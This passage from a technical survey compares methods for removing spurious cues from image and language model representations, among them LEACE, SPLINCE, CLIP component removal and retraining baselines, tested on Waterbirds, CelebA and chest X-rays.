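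A more direct test of collateral damage is to edit a model that never learned the bias. Holstege and colleagues did this only with text. They trained BERT to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, using only pairs whose second sentence did not end in two exclamation marks. The model could not have learned to use this punctuation as a cue, so removing the cue should not have affected its accuracy. They fitted each edit on data in which the punctuation did predict the answer. Only joint subspace estimation did not reduce accuracy. The other edits reduced it more as the correlation between punctuation and answer grew stronger.

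On a BERT model trained with the cue, however, joint subspace estimation did only about as well as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had mixed the class and the cue in the representation. Their method assumes that the two, or at least enough of each, occupy perpendicular directions. An image classifier could mix them too.

Another remedy is to remove the correlation from the data used to fit the edit. If the four groups in the two-coordinate model had equal weight, the covariance of the representation with the cue would be $(0, 1)$, so even ordinary LEACE would delete only $b$. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used rebalanced data to separate Waterbirds representations into core, spurious and other features. They did this with a linear autoencoder, which transforms a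 representation linearly and then reconstructs it. Removing the spurious part improved worst-group accuracy. However, rebalancing makes estimates depend heavily on the smallest groups, such as the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Preserving the covariance with the class

SPLINCE, the method that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proposed in 2025, keeps LEACE's guarantee and adds a second condition. If the edit multiplies the representation by a matrix $P$, then

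$$P\,\operatorname{Cov}(h, b) = 0, \qquad P\,\operatorname{Cov}(h, s) = \operatorname{Cov}(h, s).$$

The first condition hides the cue from linear classifiers, and the second preserves the covariance with the class. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representation least. In the two-coordinate model, it gives

$$r(s, b) = \frac{s - 0.9b}{0.19}\,(1,\; 0.9).$$

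The edit moves a typical majority image from $(1, 1)$ to about $(0.53, 0.47)$ and a minority image from $(1, -1)$ to $(10, 9)$. It preserves the covariance with the class only because it magnifies the minority images so much. The first coordinate is still 19 times larger for minority images than for majority ones, the same ratio as after LEACE. The edit also magnifies the noise, so majority images are no easier to classify.

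SPLINCE and LEACE erase the same directions, so the earlier result applies: a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights gives the same predictions after either edit. To see why, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the two projections. The difference $h - P_A h$ lies entirely in the erased directions, so $P_B$ deletes it and

$$P_B(P_A h) = P_B h.$$

A linear transformation therefore converts the result of one edit into the result of the other. A linear classifier can include that transformation in its weights, so it can produce the same scores after either edit. If the training loss has a single best solution, training will reach it after either edit.

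SPLINCE and LEACE can differ when the final layer stays fixed, or when retraining includes a penalty on large weights, because a magnified direction needs smaller weights to produce the same score. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested the penalized case on short biographies and multilingual online comments. SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE as the correlation became stronger.

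For the second case, they edited the last layer of language models without retraining. They scored how strongly people associate each occupation with men, using a stereotype score for cases like "plumber" and a factual score, based on the word's meaning, for cases like "waiter". In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a one-point increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multipliers were 15.7, 12.1 and 24.3. SPLINCE therefore strengthened the effect of factual gender instead of only preserving it.

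In their only image test, they directly edited the pixels of CelebA photographs. They selected 10,000 images so that smiling predicted glasses, then erased smiling while preserving the covariance with glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. This suggests that it preserved the signal for glasses, and perhaps exaggerated it, but does not show whether a classifier would become more accurate.

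The available image results give little reason to expect a gain after retraining. In Pont and Garth's test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.7% after either edit, although they retrained the classifier with a penalty. On the chest X-rays, retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two edits.

### Hidden overall but readable within each class

In the two-coordinate model, LEACE hides the cue from a linear classifier trained on all images. But among waterbirds, a value near 1.9 indicates land and a value near 0.1 indicates water. Within a class, a linear classifier can still identify the background 91% of the time.

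Pont and Garth trained separate linear classifiers to predict the background in landbird and waterbird images from Waterbirds. The classifiers scored 85.7 before editing and 72.4 after LEACE, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A score of 72.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, averaged over the two backgrounds. A single classifier trained on both kinds of bird scored below 10 after the edit.

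He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the class and the cue are correlated, a linear edit that hides the cue overall must either leave it linearly readable in at least one class or make the average representations of the two classes equal. SPLINCE keeps those averages different because it preserves the representations' covariance with the class, so it leaves the cue linearly readable in at least one class.

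Even erasing all nonlinear information about the background would not solve the problem. Because the kind of bird and the background are correlated, if an edited representation still contains information about the bird but cannot by itself be used to predict the background, it must help predict the background once the kind of bird is known.

In the chest X-rays, a linear classifier given the diagnosis could detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.822 before editing and 0.606 after LEACE. When small neural networks were also allowed, the AUROC after LEACE rose to 0.771. However, only a modest part of this leakage seems unavoidable. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same representations they later tested, which removes the error from applying it to new patients, linear classifiers scored only 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses.

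On CelebA, the within-class AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900 for the four pretrained models. This mostly reflects nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove. A linear classifier applied to one model's representations averaged only 0.579, and 0.619 for the third of attribute pairs with the strongest correlations.

### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues changed the goal of LEACE to match this problem. Their version computes the covariance between the representation and the cue separately within each class and removes both results, which takes at most two directions. In the two-coordinate model, it gives

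$$r(s, b) = (s,\; 0.9s).$$

The edit replaces the cue with the value the class predicts, so the background no longer affects either coordinate. Fitting the edit requires class labels, but the same formula then applies to every new image without them.

| Chest X-rays (AUROC) | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
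| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, diagnosis known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The new edit avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss in diagnostic performance and left the tube about equally detectable within each diagnosis. It also classified pneumothorax better among patients who had no tube, so the improvement does not come only from the tube shortcut. Its weakness is that only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit it showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

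On CelebA, the edit reduced the targeted loss by about two thirds for the most strongly correlated pairs and made almost no difference for the rest. The average improvement over all pairs did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had set in advance, so the evidence for a benefit is mostly limited to strongly correlated pairs.

Some edits can make a cue easier to detect within each class. He et al. tested an edit that takes the average difference between the representations of X-rays with and without a tube, and subtracts it from the representation of every X-ray with a tube. That difference includes signs of pneumothorax, so the edit also shifts the disease signal according to the tube label. This makes the tube easier to detect if the disease signal was clear and the tube signal faint. When small neural networks were given the diagnosis, their AUROC for detecting the tube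 was 0.066 to 0.142 higher on the edited representations than on the originals.

Pont and Garth instead tried to separate the bird from the background before erasing anything. They measured how much harder the bird was to predict after LEACE removed the background, then trained a small nonlinear network to transform the representation so that the difference was smaller. Applying LEACE to the transformed representation gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 13.7% for LEACE alone and 56.5% without an edit.

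Most of this gain probably comes from preserving information about the birds, because classifiers could still predict the background fairly well. The within-class score fell from 72.4 to 60.8, but a nonlinear classifier for all birds predicted the background slightly better than after LEACE alone. The transformation is also far more flexible than a linear edit and uses the bird labels. Training the same network with equal weight on all four groups, without erasure, would show how much of the gain comes from separating the concepts.

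### Which property a classifier needs

A robust classifier's scores must be independent of the cue within each class. In Waterbirds, if the scores for each class of bird have the same distribution on land and water backgrounds, then accuracy for that class is the same on both. Independence over all images is the wrong goal, because the correct label predicts the background 95% of the time in the training set, so even a perfect classifier would violate it.

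The two properties correspond to two definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier to give positive answers at the same rate in each group, and *equalized odds* requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label. When a disease is more common in one sex, demographic parity can conflict with accurate diagnosis, so equalized odds is usually the better choice. But if the labels reflect past discrimination in hiring, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds could reproduce it, and demographic parity may be worth the lower measured accuracy.

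LEACE and its within-class version equalise only averages, so a developer still has to measure accuracy in each group.

The distinction also changes how to test whether a cue is readable. When a cue predicts the label, readability is informative only if researchers measure it separately within each class. For the chest X-rays, a tester who did not know the diagnosis would prefer LEACE, because the AUROC for detecting the tube is 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after the within-class edit. Both scores are below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone, without any image, and neither shows that the tube is hidden.

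## Removing components of large pretrained models

Most of the edits described so far need images with cue labels. CLIP learns from captioned images and represents images and text in the same space, so researchers can instead describe a cue in words and look for the parts of the model that match the description.

### Classifying with text prompts

CLIP chooses the text prompt whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector $r$. Write $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the vectors of the prompts "a waterbird" and "a landbird", both scaled to length one. The length of $r$ affects both similarities equally, so the answer is "waterbird" exactly when

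$$(t_w - t_l)^\top r > 0.$$

Zero-shot classification is therefore linear classification whose weights come from text. A phrase like "forest background" also has a vector in this space, so a user can describe a suspected bias in words and measure how well an image, or one part of the model's computation, matches it.

This classifier never trains on Waterbirds, so its errors there must come from pretraining and from the wording of the prompts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird". A picture of a lake matches the second prompt fairly well whatever bird is in it, so some of the apparent bias may come from the word "water" in the class name. Prompts that name species would help separate the effect of wording from that of pretraining.

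### Switching off parts of the network

Many CLIP models process images with a *vision transformer*, which cuts a photograph into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*. A head gathers information from some of the patches and adds the result to a running total. Apart from a rescaling, the final representation is the sum of these contributions and those of the network's other components. If $r_i$ is the contribution of part $i$, the classification score is also a sum:

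$$(t_w - t_l)^\top r = \sum_i (t_w - t_l)^\top r_i.$$

Suppose a photograph of a waterbird in a forest gets +2 from the heads that respond to the bird and −3 from the heads that respond to the place. The total is −1, so CLIP classifies the bird as a landbird. If the heads that respond to the place contributed 0 for every image, the total would be +2 and the classification would be correct.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for heads like these. They found that most of the direct contributions that matter for classification come from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in ViT-L, the model they studied most closely. Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head with sentences chosen from 3,498 that ChatGPT generated. It picks the sentence whose vector accounts for the most variation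 in the head's output across many images, subtracts that variation and repeats. The descriptions of one head included "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", while those of another were about arches, triangles and ovals.

The researchers read these descriptions and marked the heads that seemed to specialise in geographic location or the image's setting. They then replaced each marked head's contribution with its average over a set of images. This gives every image the same evidence about location, much as projection gives every image the same component along the bias direction.

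Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide the heads into smaller parts. For each head, a weight matrix $W$ determines what it adds to the running total. They decompose this matrix into *singular vectors*:

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top.$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $u_j$ by $\sigma_j$ and adds that amount of $v_j$ to the output. The last four layers of ViT-L contain 4,096 such terms. The researchers' method, SITH, describes each $v_j$ as a combination of five concepts from a large dictionary, favouring concepts related to one another. The concepts for one vector included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california".

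A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to "background" or "location". Gentile and colleagues set $\sigma_j$ to zero for every vector with a rating of 3 or more. The method needs no labelled images, but it uses an average image vector to align images with text.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent:

| Model and parts removed | Unedited | Random parts removed | Location or background parts removed |
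|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, heads (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L, heads (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H, heads (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| ViT-L, heads (repeated by Gentile and colleagues) | 47.9 | – | 68.0 |
| ViT-L, singular vectors (Gentile and colleagues) | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |

For their random controls, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result, whereas Gentile and colleagues averaged five trials. The best of five is a demanding comparison, and removing the location heads still beat it by 15.2 points on ViT-L, but by only 5.2 points on ViT-B.

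ViT-H is the largest of the three models and improved the least. One possible reason is that the edit removes only what a head adds directly to the final representation. If an earlier layer passes information about the background to a head that mostly represents animals, that head can still add the background information to the final representation. Even without an edit, larger CLIP models are not reliably better on the worst group.

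Gentile and colleagues conclude that removing singular vectors works better than removing whole heads (70.6% versus 68.0%). But when they reran the head removal, they set the heads' contributions to zero. The original version set them to their average and scored 72.9%, higher than either result, on what appears to be the same model. The results therefore don't establish that removing smaller parts gives a better edit, but they do suggest that the choice of replacement matters.

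Neither paper's main results include the edited model's accuracy on ImageNet or any other unrelated task.

### Splitting the representation into concepts

Other methods leave the network alone and divide its final representation into concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. Let the columns of $C$ be the text vectors for this vocabulary, and let $z$ be the image's representation after subtracting the average image vector. SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that minimise

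$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

The first term measures how much the weighted sum of concepts differs from the image. The second keeps most weights at zero, so a typical image gets 5 to 20 concepts. To remove a concept, the researchers set its weight to zero and rebuild the representation from the rest.

Removing "forest" with SpLiCE doesn't change the representation of an image that has no weight on "forest", whereas projection usually changes such images too. But SpLiCE alters the representation before it removes anything, because its concepts don't capture all of it. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on one set of everyday objects (Caltech101) and from 92% to 83% on another (VOC 2007), but barely changed on two other datasets. Subtracting only the removed concept's contribution from the original representation would avoid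 this loss, although traces of the cue could remain in the part that the concepts don't capture.

For Waterbirds, Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the concept weights, so here the classifier could learn the dataset's own correlation. They then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. On the standard test set, this would mean classifying about 77 more of these waterbirds correctly and about 23 fewer of these landbirds.

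The paper doesn't report accuracy for the two groups with water backgrounds. The edit removed only land concepts, so concepts such as "ocean" may still bias the model's prediction for a landbird on water. A complete test would remove both kinds of background concept and report accuracy for all four groups. The paper also reports no result on an unrelated task after this edit.

Zhao and colleagues learn the concept vectors from the images instead of taking them from a vocabulary. They put the representations of many images into a matrix $A$, one row per image, and approximate it as

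$$A \approx Z Y^\top.$$

The columns of $Y$ are 50 perpendicular concept vectors, and $Z$ records how much of each vector an image contains. Many choices of $Y$ fit equally well, because one can rotate the vectors together without changing the product. The researchers choose among them with Varimax, a standard statistical method that looks for a rotation in which each image has large values on a few concepts and values near zero on the others.

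To find the background vectors, they wrote descriptions in the form "A {bird type} with a {background type} background". If the descriptions that best matched a vector mentioned the same background but different birds, they treated that vector as spurious and set its values in $Z$ to zero.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
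| Original representation | 84.8 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Rebuilt without the spurious concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The middle row controls for the effect of rebuilding the representation. On Waterbirds, rebuilding made little difference, so almost all of the 22.6-point gain came from removing the background concepts. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 0.9 points, 0.7 of which came from rebuilding alone. This version of CelebA uses eyeglasses as the cue instead of gender, so the results are not comparable with those for the usual benchmark.

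The Waterbirds figures may not be comparable with those in other papers either. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for the dataset, which is the size of its training set. If they tested on those images, the smallest group had 56 images, so a single answer would change that group's accuracy by 1.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But accuracy averaged over the classes rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a model that gave the same answer for every photograph would score 1/182, or about 0.5%, on that measure. The edited model may therefore have gained mostly by predicting a common class more often. They don't report accuracy on tasks unrelated to the removed cue.

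They prove that Varimax can recover the true concepts if, among other conditions, the amounts of the different concepts in an image are statistically independent. A spurious correlation violates this condition, because the amount of "forest" then helps predict the amount of "landbird". The proof therefore does not cover the case they use the method for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* also learns its concepts, but it can learn many more of them than the representation has dimensions. It is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct a representation $h$ from a long list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any given image. A common version computes

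$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

and training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The second term penalises active features. Ideally, each feature comes to represent one recognisable thing, such as striped fur or a beach. Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most. They can remove feature $j$ by replacing $h$ with $h - z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is column $j$ of $W_d$.

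Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to analyse vision-language models, but Gentile and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the earlier literature. Autoencoders trained on similar datasets can learn entirely different features, and a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one takes its place. For example, a water feature might stay at zero in beach photographs because a beach feature accounts for the water. Removing the water feature would then leave the water cue in those photographs.

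These weaknesses matter more for editing a model than for browsing its concepts, because editing requires finding every feature that carries the cue. The Waterbirds comparisons by Gandelsman, Gentile, Zhao and their colleagues don't include a sparse autoencoder, so they don't show how well one would work.

### Steering a feature and removing a bias

Researchers often test a feature by *steering* it, which means increasing or decreasing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. If increasing a "beach" feature makes a model describe beaches, the feature affects the output. But the model may not have relied on that feature when it misclassified a bird, and other features may carry the same information.

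An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues on CelebA illustrates the difference. They removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the SpLiCE representation and tested whether the model could still recognise glasses and gender:

| Accuracy | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, before removal | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot, after removal | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Trained linear classifier, before removal | 0.88 | 0.89 |
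| Trained linear classifier, after removal | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The edit clearly affects what it targets, but the results do not show that it removes a bias, because glasses did not mislead the classifier in either task. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to start with a classifier that misjudges some other property because of glasses, then measure whether the edit corrects those mistakes.

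The removal also affected gender more than the paper suggests by calling it surgical. The trained classifier's error rate rose from 11% to 15%, an increase of over a third. Glasses may be correlated with gender in CelebA, in which case the classifier lost a cue it had been using. Otherwise, the removal damaged gender information unrelated to glasses.

The glasses scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many people in the test set wear glasses. If half do, 0.69 is still well above guessing, so the model keeps much of the information about glasses. If the test set has CelebA's natural mix, in which few people wear glasses, always answering "no glasses" would probably score higher than even the unedited model.

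Removing components whose labels match the target concept can also have very little effect. Gentile and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to find singular vectors related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, then removed or reversed them so that the edited model would retrieve safe images and captions even for unsafe queries. The right safe image appeared in the top ten results for 29.3% of unsafe text queries before the edit and 29.5% after it. When unsafe images were used to retrieve captions, the share rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Results for safe queries changed by at most 0.6 points, so the edit did little harm. The remaining vectors probably carried most of the same information.

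### Clipping harmful evidence in ImageNet classifiers

SpuFix, which *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) proposed for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, tests for a specific mistake. The main example is a classifier that labels images of a red bird feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is present. The feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

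The method starts with the activations just before the final layer and multiplies each by its weight for a given class. It then finds the directions in which these products vary most among the training images of that class, a procedure known as principal component analysis. The score for class $k$ becomes

$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$, measured relative to the class average. One component for hummingbirds responds mainly to feeders.

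For each class, a person looked at ten components, each shown with the five training images that activated it most, heatmaps, and a picture that the researchers generated by changing a grey image to maximise the component. The person marked a component as spurious if these images consistently emphasised something other than the class object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

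SpuFix then removes only the positive contributions of the spurious components $S_k$:

$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0).$$

SpuFix stops a feeder from raising the score for "hummingbird", though the absence of a feeder can still lower it slightly. The edit should leave the scores of most hummingbird images without a feeder unchanged. Suppose 15% of the hummingbird images contain a feeder and get an average contribution of +5 from it. Contributions average zero over the class, so the other images average about −0.9, and SpuFix leaves negative contributions as they are. When a hummingbird is photographed at a feeder, the network loses that evidence and has to recognise the hummingbird from the bird alone.

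To apply SpuFix to a different classifier without having people mark the components again, the researchers find the direction in its activations with the largest covariance with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. This is the same idea as the pattern version of a concept activation vector, but it uses the component's strength instead of a yes-or-no cue label.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the edit on real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the class object. They report that it consistently reduced reliance on these features, even in the strongest classifiers they tested, with "negligible impact on test accuracy" on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is better evidence about unaffected images than the CLIP experiments on Waterbirds. However, overall accuracy could hide some damage, since it would fall by less than half a point if each of the 233 edited classes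 lost two points.

The test photographs may favour the method. The researchers used the components to find them, so the photographs are likely to activate exactly what the edit removes. This matters less for the other classifiers, because the components came from a different network.

### Parts that carry several concepts

All of these edits assume that some parts of the model carry the cue and little else. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role. Even a head with a clear role, such as the one they labelled "Colors", could carry both the colour of a bird's feathers and the colour of the water behind it. Its descriptions include both "Image with a red color" and "Minimalist white backdrop". Removing the head could make birds harder to recognise, while keeping it could leave part of the background in the representation.

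The problem is worse in versions of CLIP that use a ResNet instead of a vision transformer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that these models have few attention heads compared with the number of concepts they learn, so each head encodes several. The paper therefore divides each head's output into the contributions of individual neurons.

Singular vectors are smaller than heads, but they can also mix concepts. One vector in ViT-L matched "winterwear", "late december" and "barren trees in winter", which combines clothing, a season and a background. Mixing can occur because singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another, while the directions a model uses to store concepts need not be. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, so a vector for forests and a vector for feathers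 could become two mixtures of both. Zhao and colleagues saw similar mixtures, including a vector that grouped furniture with animals, when they applied singular vectors to CLIP's representations without a further rotation.

Whether a component is spurious also depends on the task. Background is a spurious cue for identifying birds but a core feature for recognising scenes. People use the same CLIP model for both, and an edit to its weights affects every task. Removing the background components for Waterbirds would probably cause a large drop in accuracy on scenes, which researchers could measure on a dataset such as SUN397. If they keep the original model and use the edited one only to classify birds, the drop on scenes doesn't matter, but they would still need to check other bird datasets.

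### Choosing parts when the cue is already known

The four CLIP edits tested on Waterbirds all used the knowledge that background was the spurious cue. Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads for that reason. Gentile and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the words "background" and "location", and Zhao and colleagues included background types in their descriptions. The list that Bhalla and colleagues removed closely matches how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset, which used bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds.

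These experiments show how well one can remove a cue after identifying it. That is useful because a hospital, for example, may already know that its scans carry a watermark. But the experiments don't show that reading the descriptions of 64 heads or 4,096 vectors would reveal an unknown cue. Someone looking for a bias in a bird classifier might just as reasonably remove the components for colour or texture, and nobody has reported how that would affect worst-group accuracy.

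SpLiCE offers some help to people trying to discover spurious cues. In the Waterbirds training set, "bamboo" had the largest weight of any concept for landbirds, at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, the two weights were 0.010 and 0.008. Someone who knew nothing about the dataset would probably notice the difference in the training set, but would still have to decide that bamboo doesn't define a landbird. The same comparison would be harder for a cue that has no common name.

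SpuFix depends less on prior knowledge, because the people who marked the components looked at every ImageNet class without a list of expected cues. In a comparable test for CLIP, someone would see the class names and the descriptions of the parts, but not the name of the cue, and choose which parts to remove. Researchers could also run the whole procedure with an irrelevant word such as "clothing" in place of "background". That would be a stricter control than removing random parts, because the parts removed for "clothing" would have a consistent meaning, like those removed for "background".

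## Editing compared with retraining

Most representation edits require images with cue labels, and anyone who has such images could instead use them to retrain part of the network. Editing is therefore useful only if it repairs the network better than retraining does, or about as well with less data or computation.

### Rewriting a rule from one example

An early comparison favoured editing. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues changed the weights of one layer so that a network would treat one concept as another. They adapted a method Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. In the simplest case, the layer multiplies the vector $k$ for each image region by a matrix $W$ and outputs the result.

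Suppose CLIP mistakes a teapot for an iPod because someone has attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to it. The researchers take a photograph of the teapot and a copy in which a white patch covers the word. They want the layer to respond to the word as it responds to the patch. Let $k^*$ be the layer's input at the position of the word, and $v^*$ its output at the same position in the patched copy. The new weights $W'$ should bring $W'k^*$ as close as possible to $v^*$, and they have the form

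$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the inputs for the word, and $C$ records how the inputs for other concepts vary. The method fits only the vector $\Lambda$. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(d^\top C^{-1}k)$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $d$.

Editing the network with one example corrected every error that the word "iPod" caused in the test photographs. Fine-tuning all the later layers on the same example corrected many of the errors, but less reliably. It also made the network associate the word with the object in the example, become worse at recognising real iPods, or both.

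In another test, Santurkar and colleagues edited an ImageNet classifier to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. Their only example was a picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with snow. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning did not help. They also checked whether the edit reduced accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, where harm was most likely. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct classifications.

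A single image is close to the worst case for fine-tuning, because a network can fit one image in many ways that don't generalise. The edit also had information that fine-tuning lacked, namely where the concept was in the image and what the layer's output should be there. These results are good evidence for editing when there is almost no data, but they are little help in predicting what happens with hundreds of labelled images.

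### Four ways to retrain

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), as Delzer and Bender describe it, retrains only the last layer, using a dataset with equal numbers of images from every group. The cue doesn't predict the label in this dataset, so relying on it no longer reduces the loss. The smallest group limits the size of the dataset. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced dataset drawn from it would have only 224. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method, recommend using images that the network has not already trained on.

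*RR-ClArC* starts from the same bias direction $v$ as projection (P-ClArC), but fine-tunes the network with a penalty for responding to it. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_h\,[\,m \cdot g(h)\,]\cdot v\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $g(h)$ is the list of scores for all classes and $m$ gives each class a weight. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts it, which is not possible with a single projection.

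In the last layer, where the score is $w^\top h + c$, the gradient is $w$ and the penalty is $\lambda(w^\top v)^2$. As $\lambda$ increases, training pushes $w^\top v$ towards zero, which leads to the same classifier as projecting out $v$ and retraining the last layer. In earlier layers, the penalty limits only the effect of small movements along $v$. A network could satisfy it and still give different scores to images with faint and opaque watermarks, as long as small changes in opacity had no effect near either value.

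*Group DRO* can change every weight in the network. It minimises the average loss on whichever group $G$ has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_G\, \frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Group DRO trains on all groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_G}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, to favour small groups. The addition for a group of 8 images is then seven times as large as for a group of 392. But a large network can memorise 8 images, after which their loss is close to zero and no longer affects training. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

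*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) adds new images to the training data. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, decides which class the new image shows. Suppose the generator only makes the watermark more opaque, and the network now classifies the face as smiling. The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so the researchers add the image to the training data with the label "not smiling". Such images add examples to the minority groups. If the generator has changed the mouth instead, and the teacher agrees that the face is now smiling, the researchers discard the image.

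| Method | What it changes | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | The last layer | Class and cue, for enough images to build a balanced set |
| P-ClArC | Adds a projection, with optional retraining of later layers | Class and cue, for a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | The network's weights | Class and cue, for a representative sample |
| Group DRO | All the network's weights | Class and cue, for all training and validation images |
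| CFKD | The last layer or more | Class, plus the teacher's label for every generated image |

CFKD is the only one of these methods that can work when the minority groups are empty. DFR and Group DRO need images from every group, and the two ClArC methods need at least one class that contains both values of the cue.

### Five methods on small datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of all five methods on the same biased networks. They used five datasets, four of them in both a symmetric and an asymmetric version. Each of these eight versions has 1,000 images for training and validation, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. They left the fifth, the follicle dataset, unmodified. In Squares, the only fully synthetic dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background.

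The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. All methods except CFKD had the true cue labels.

| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
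| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
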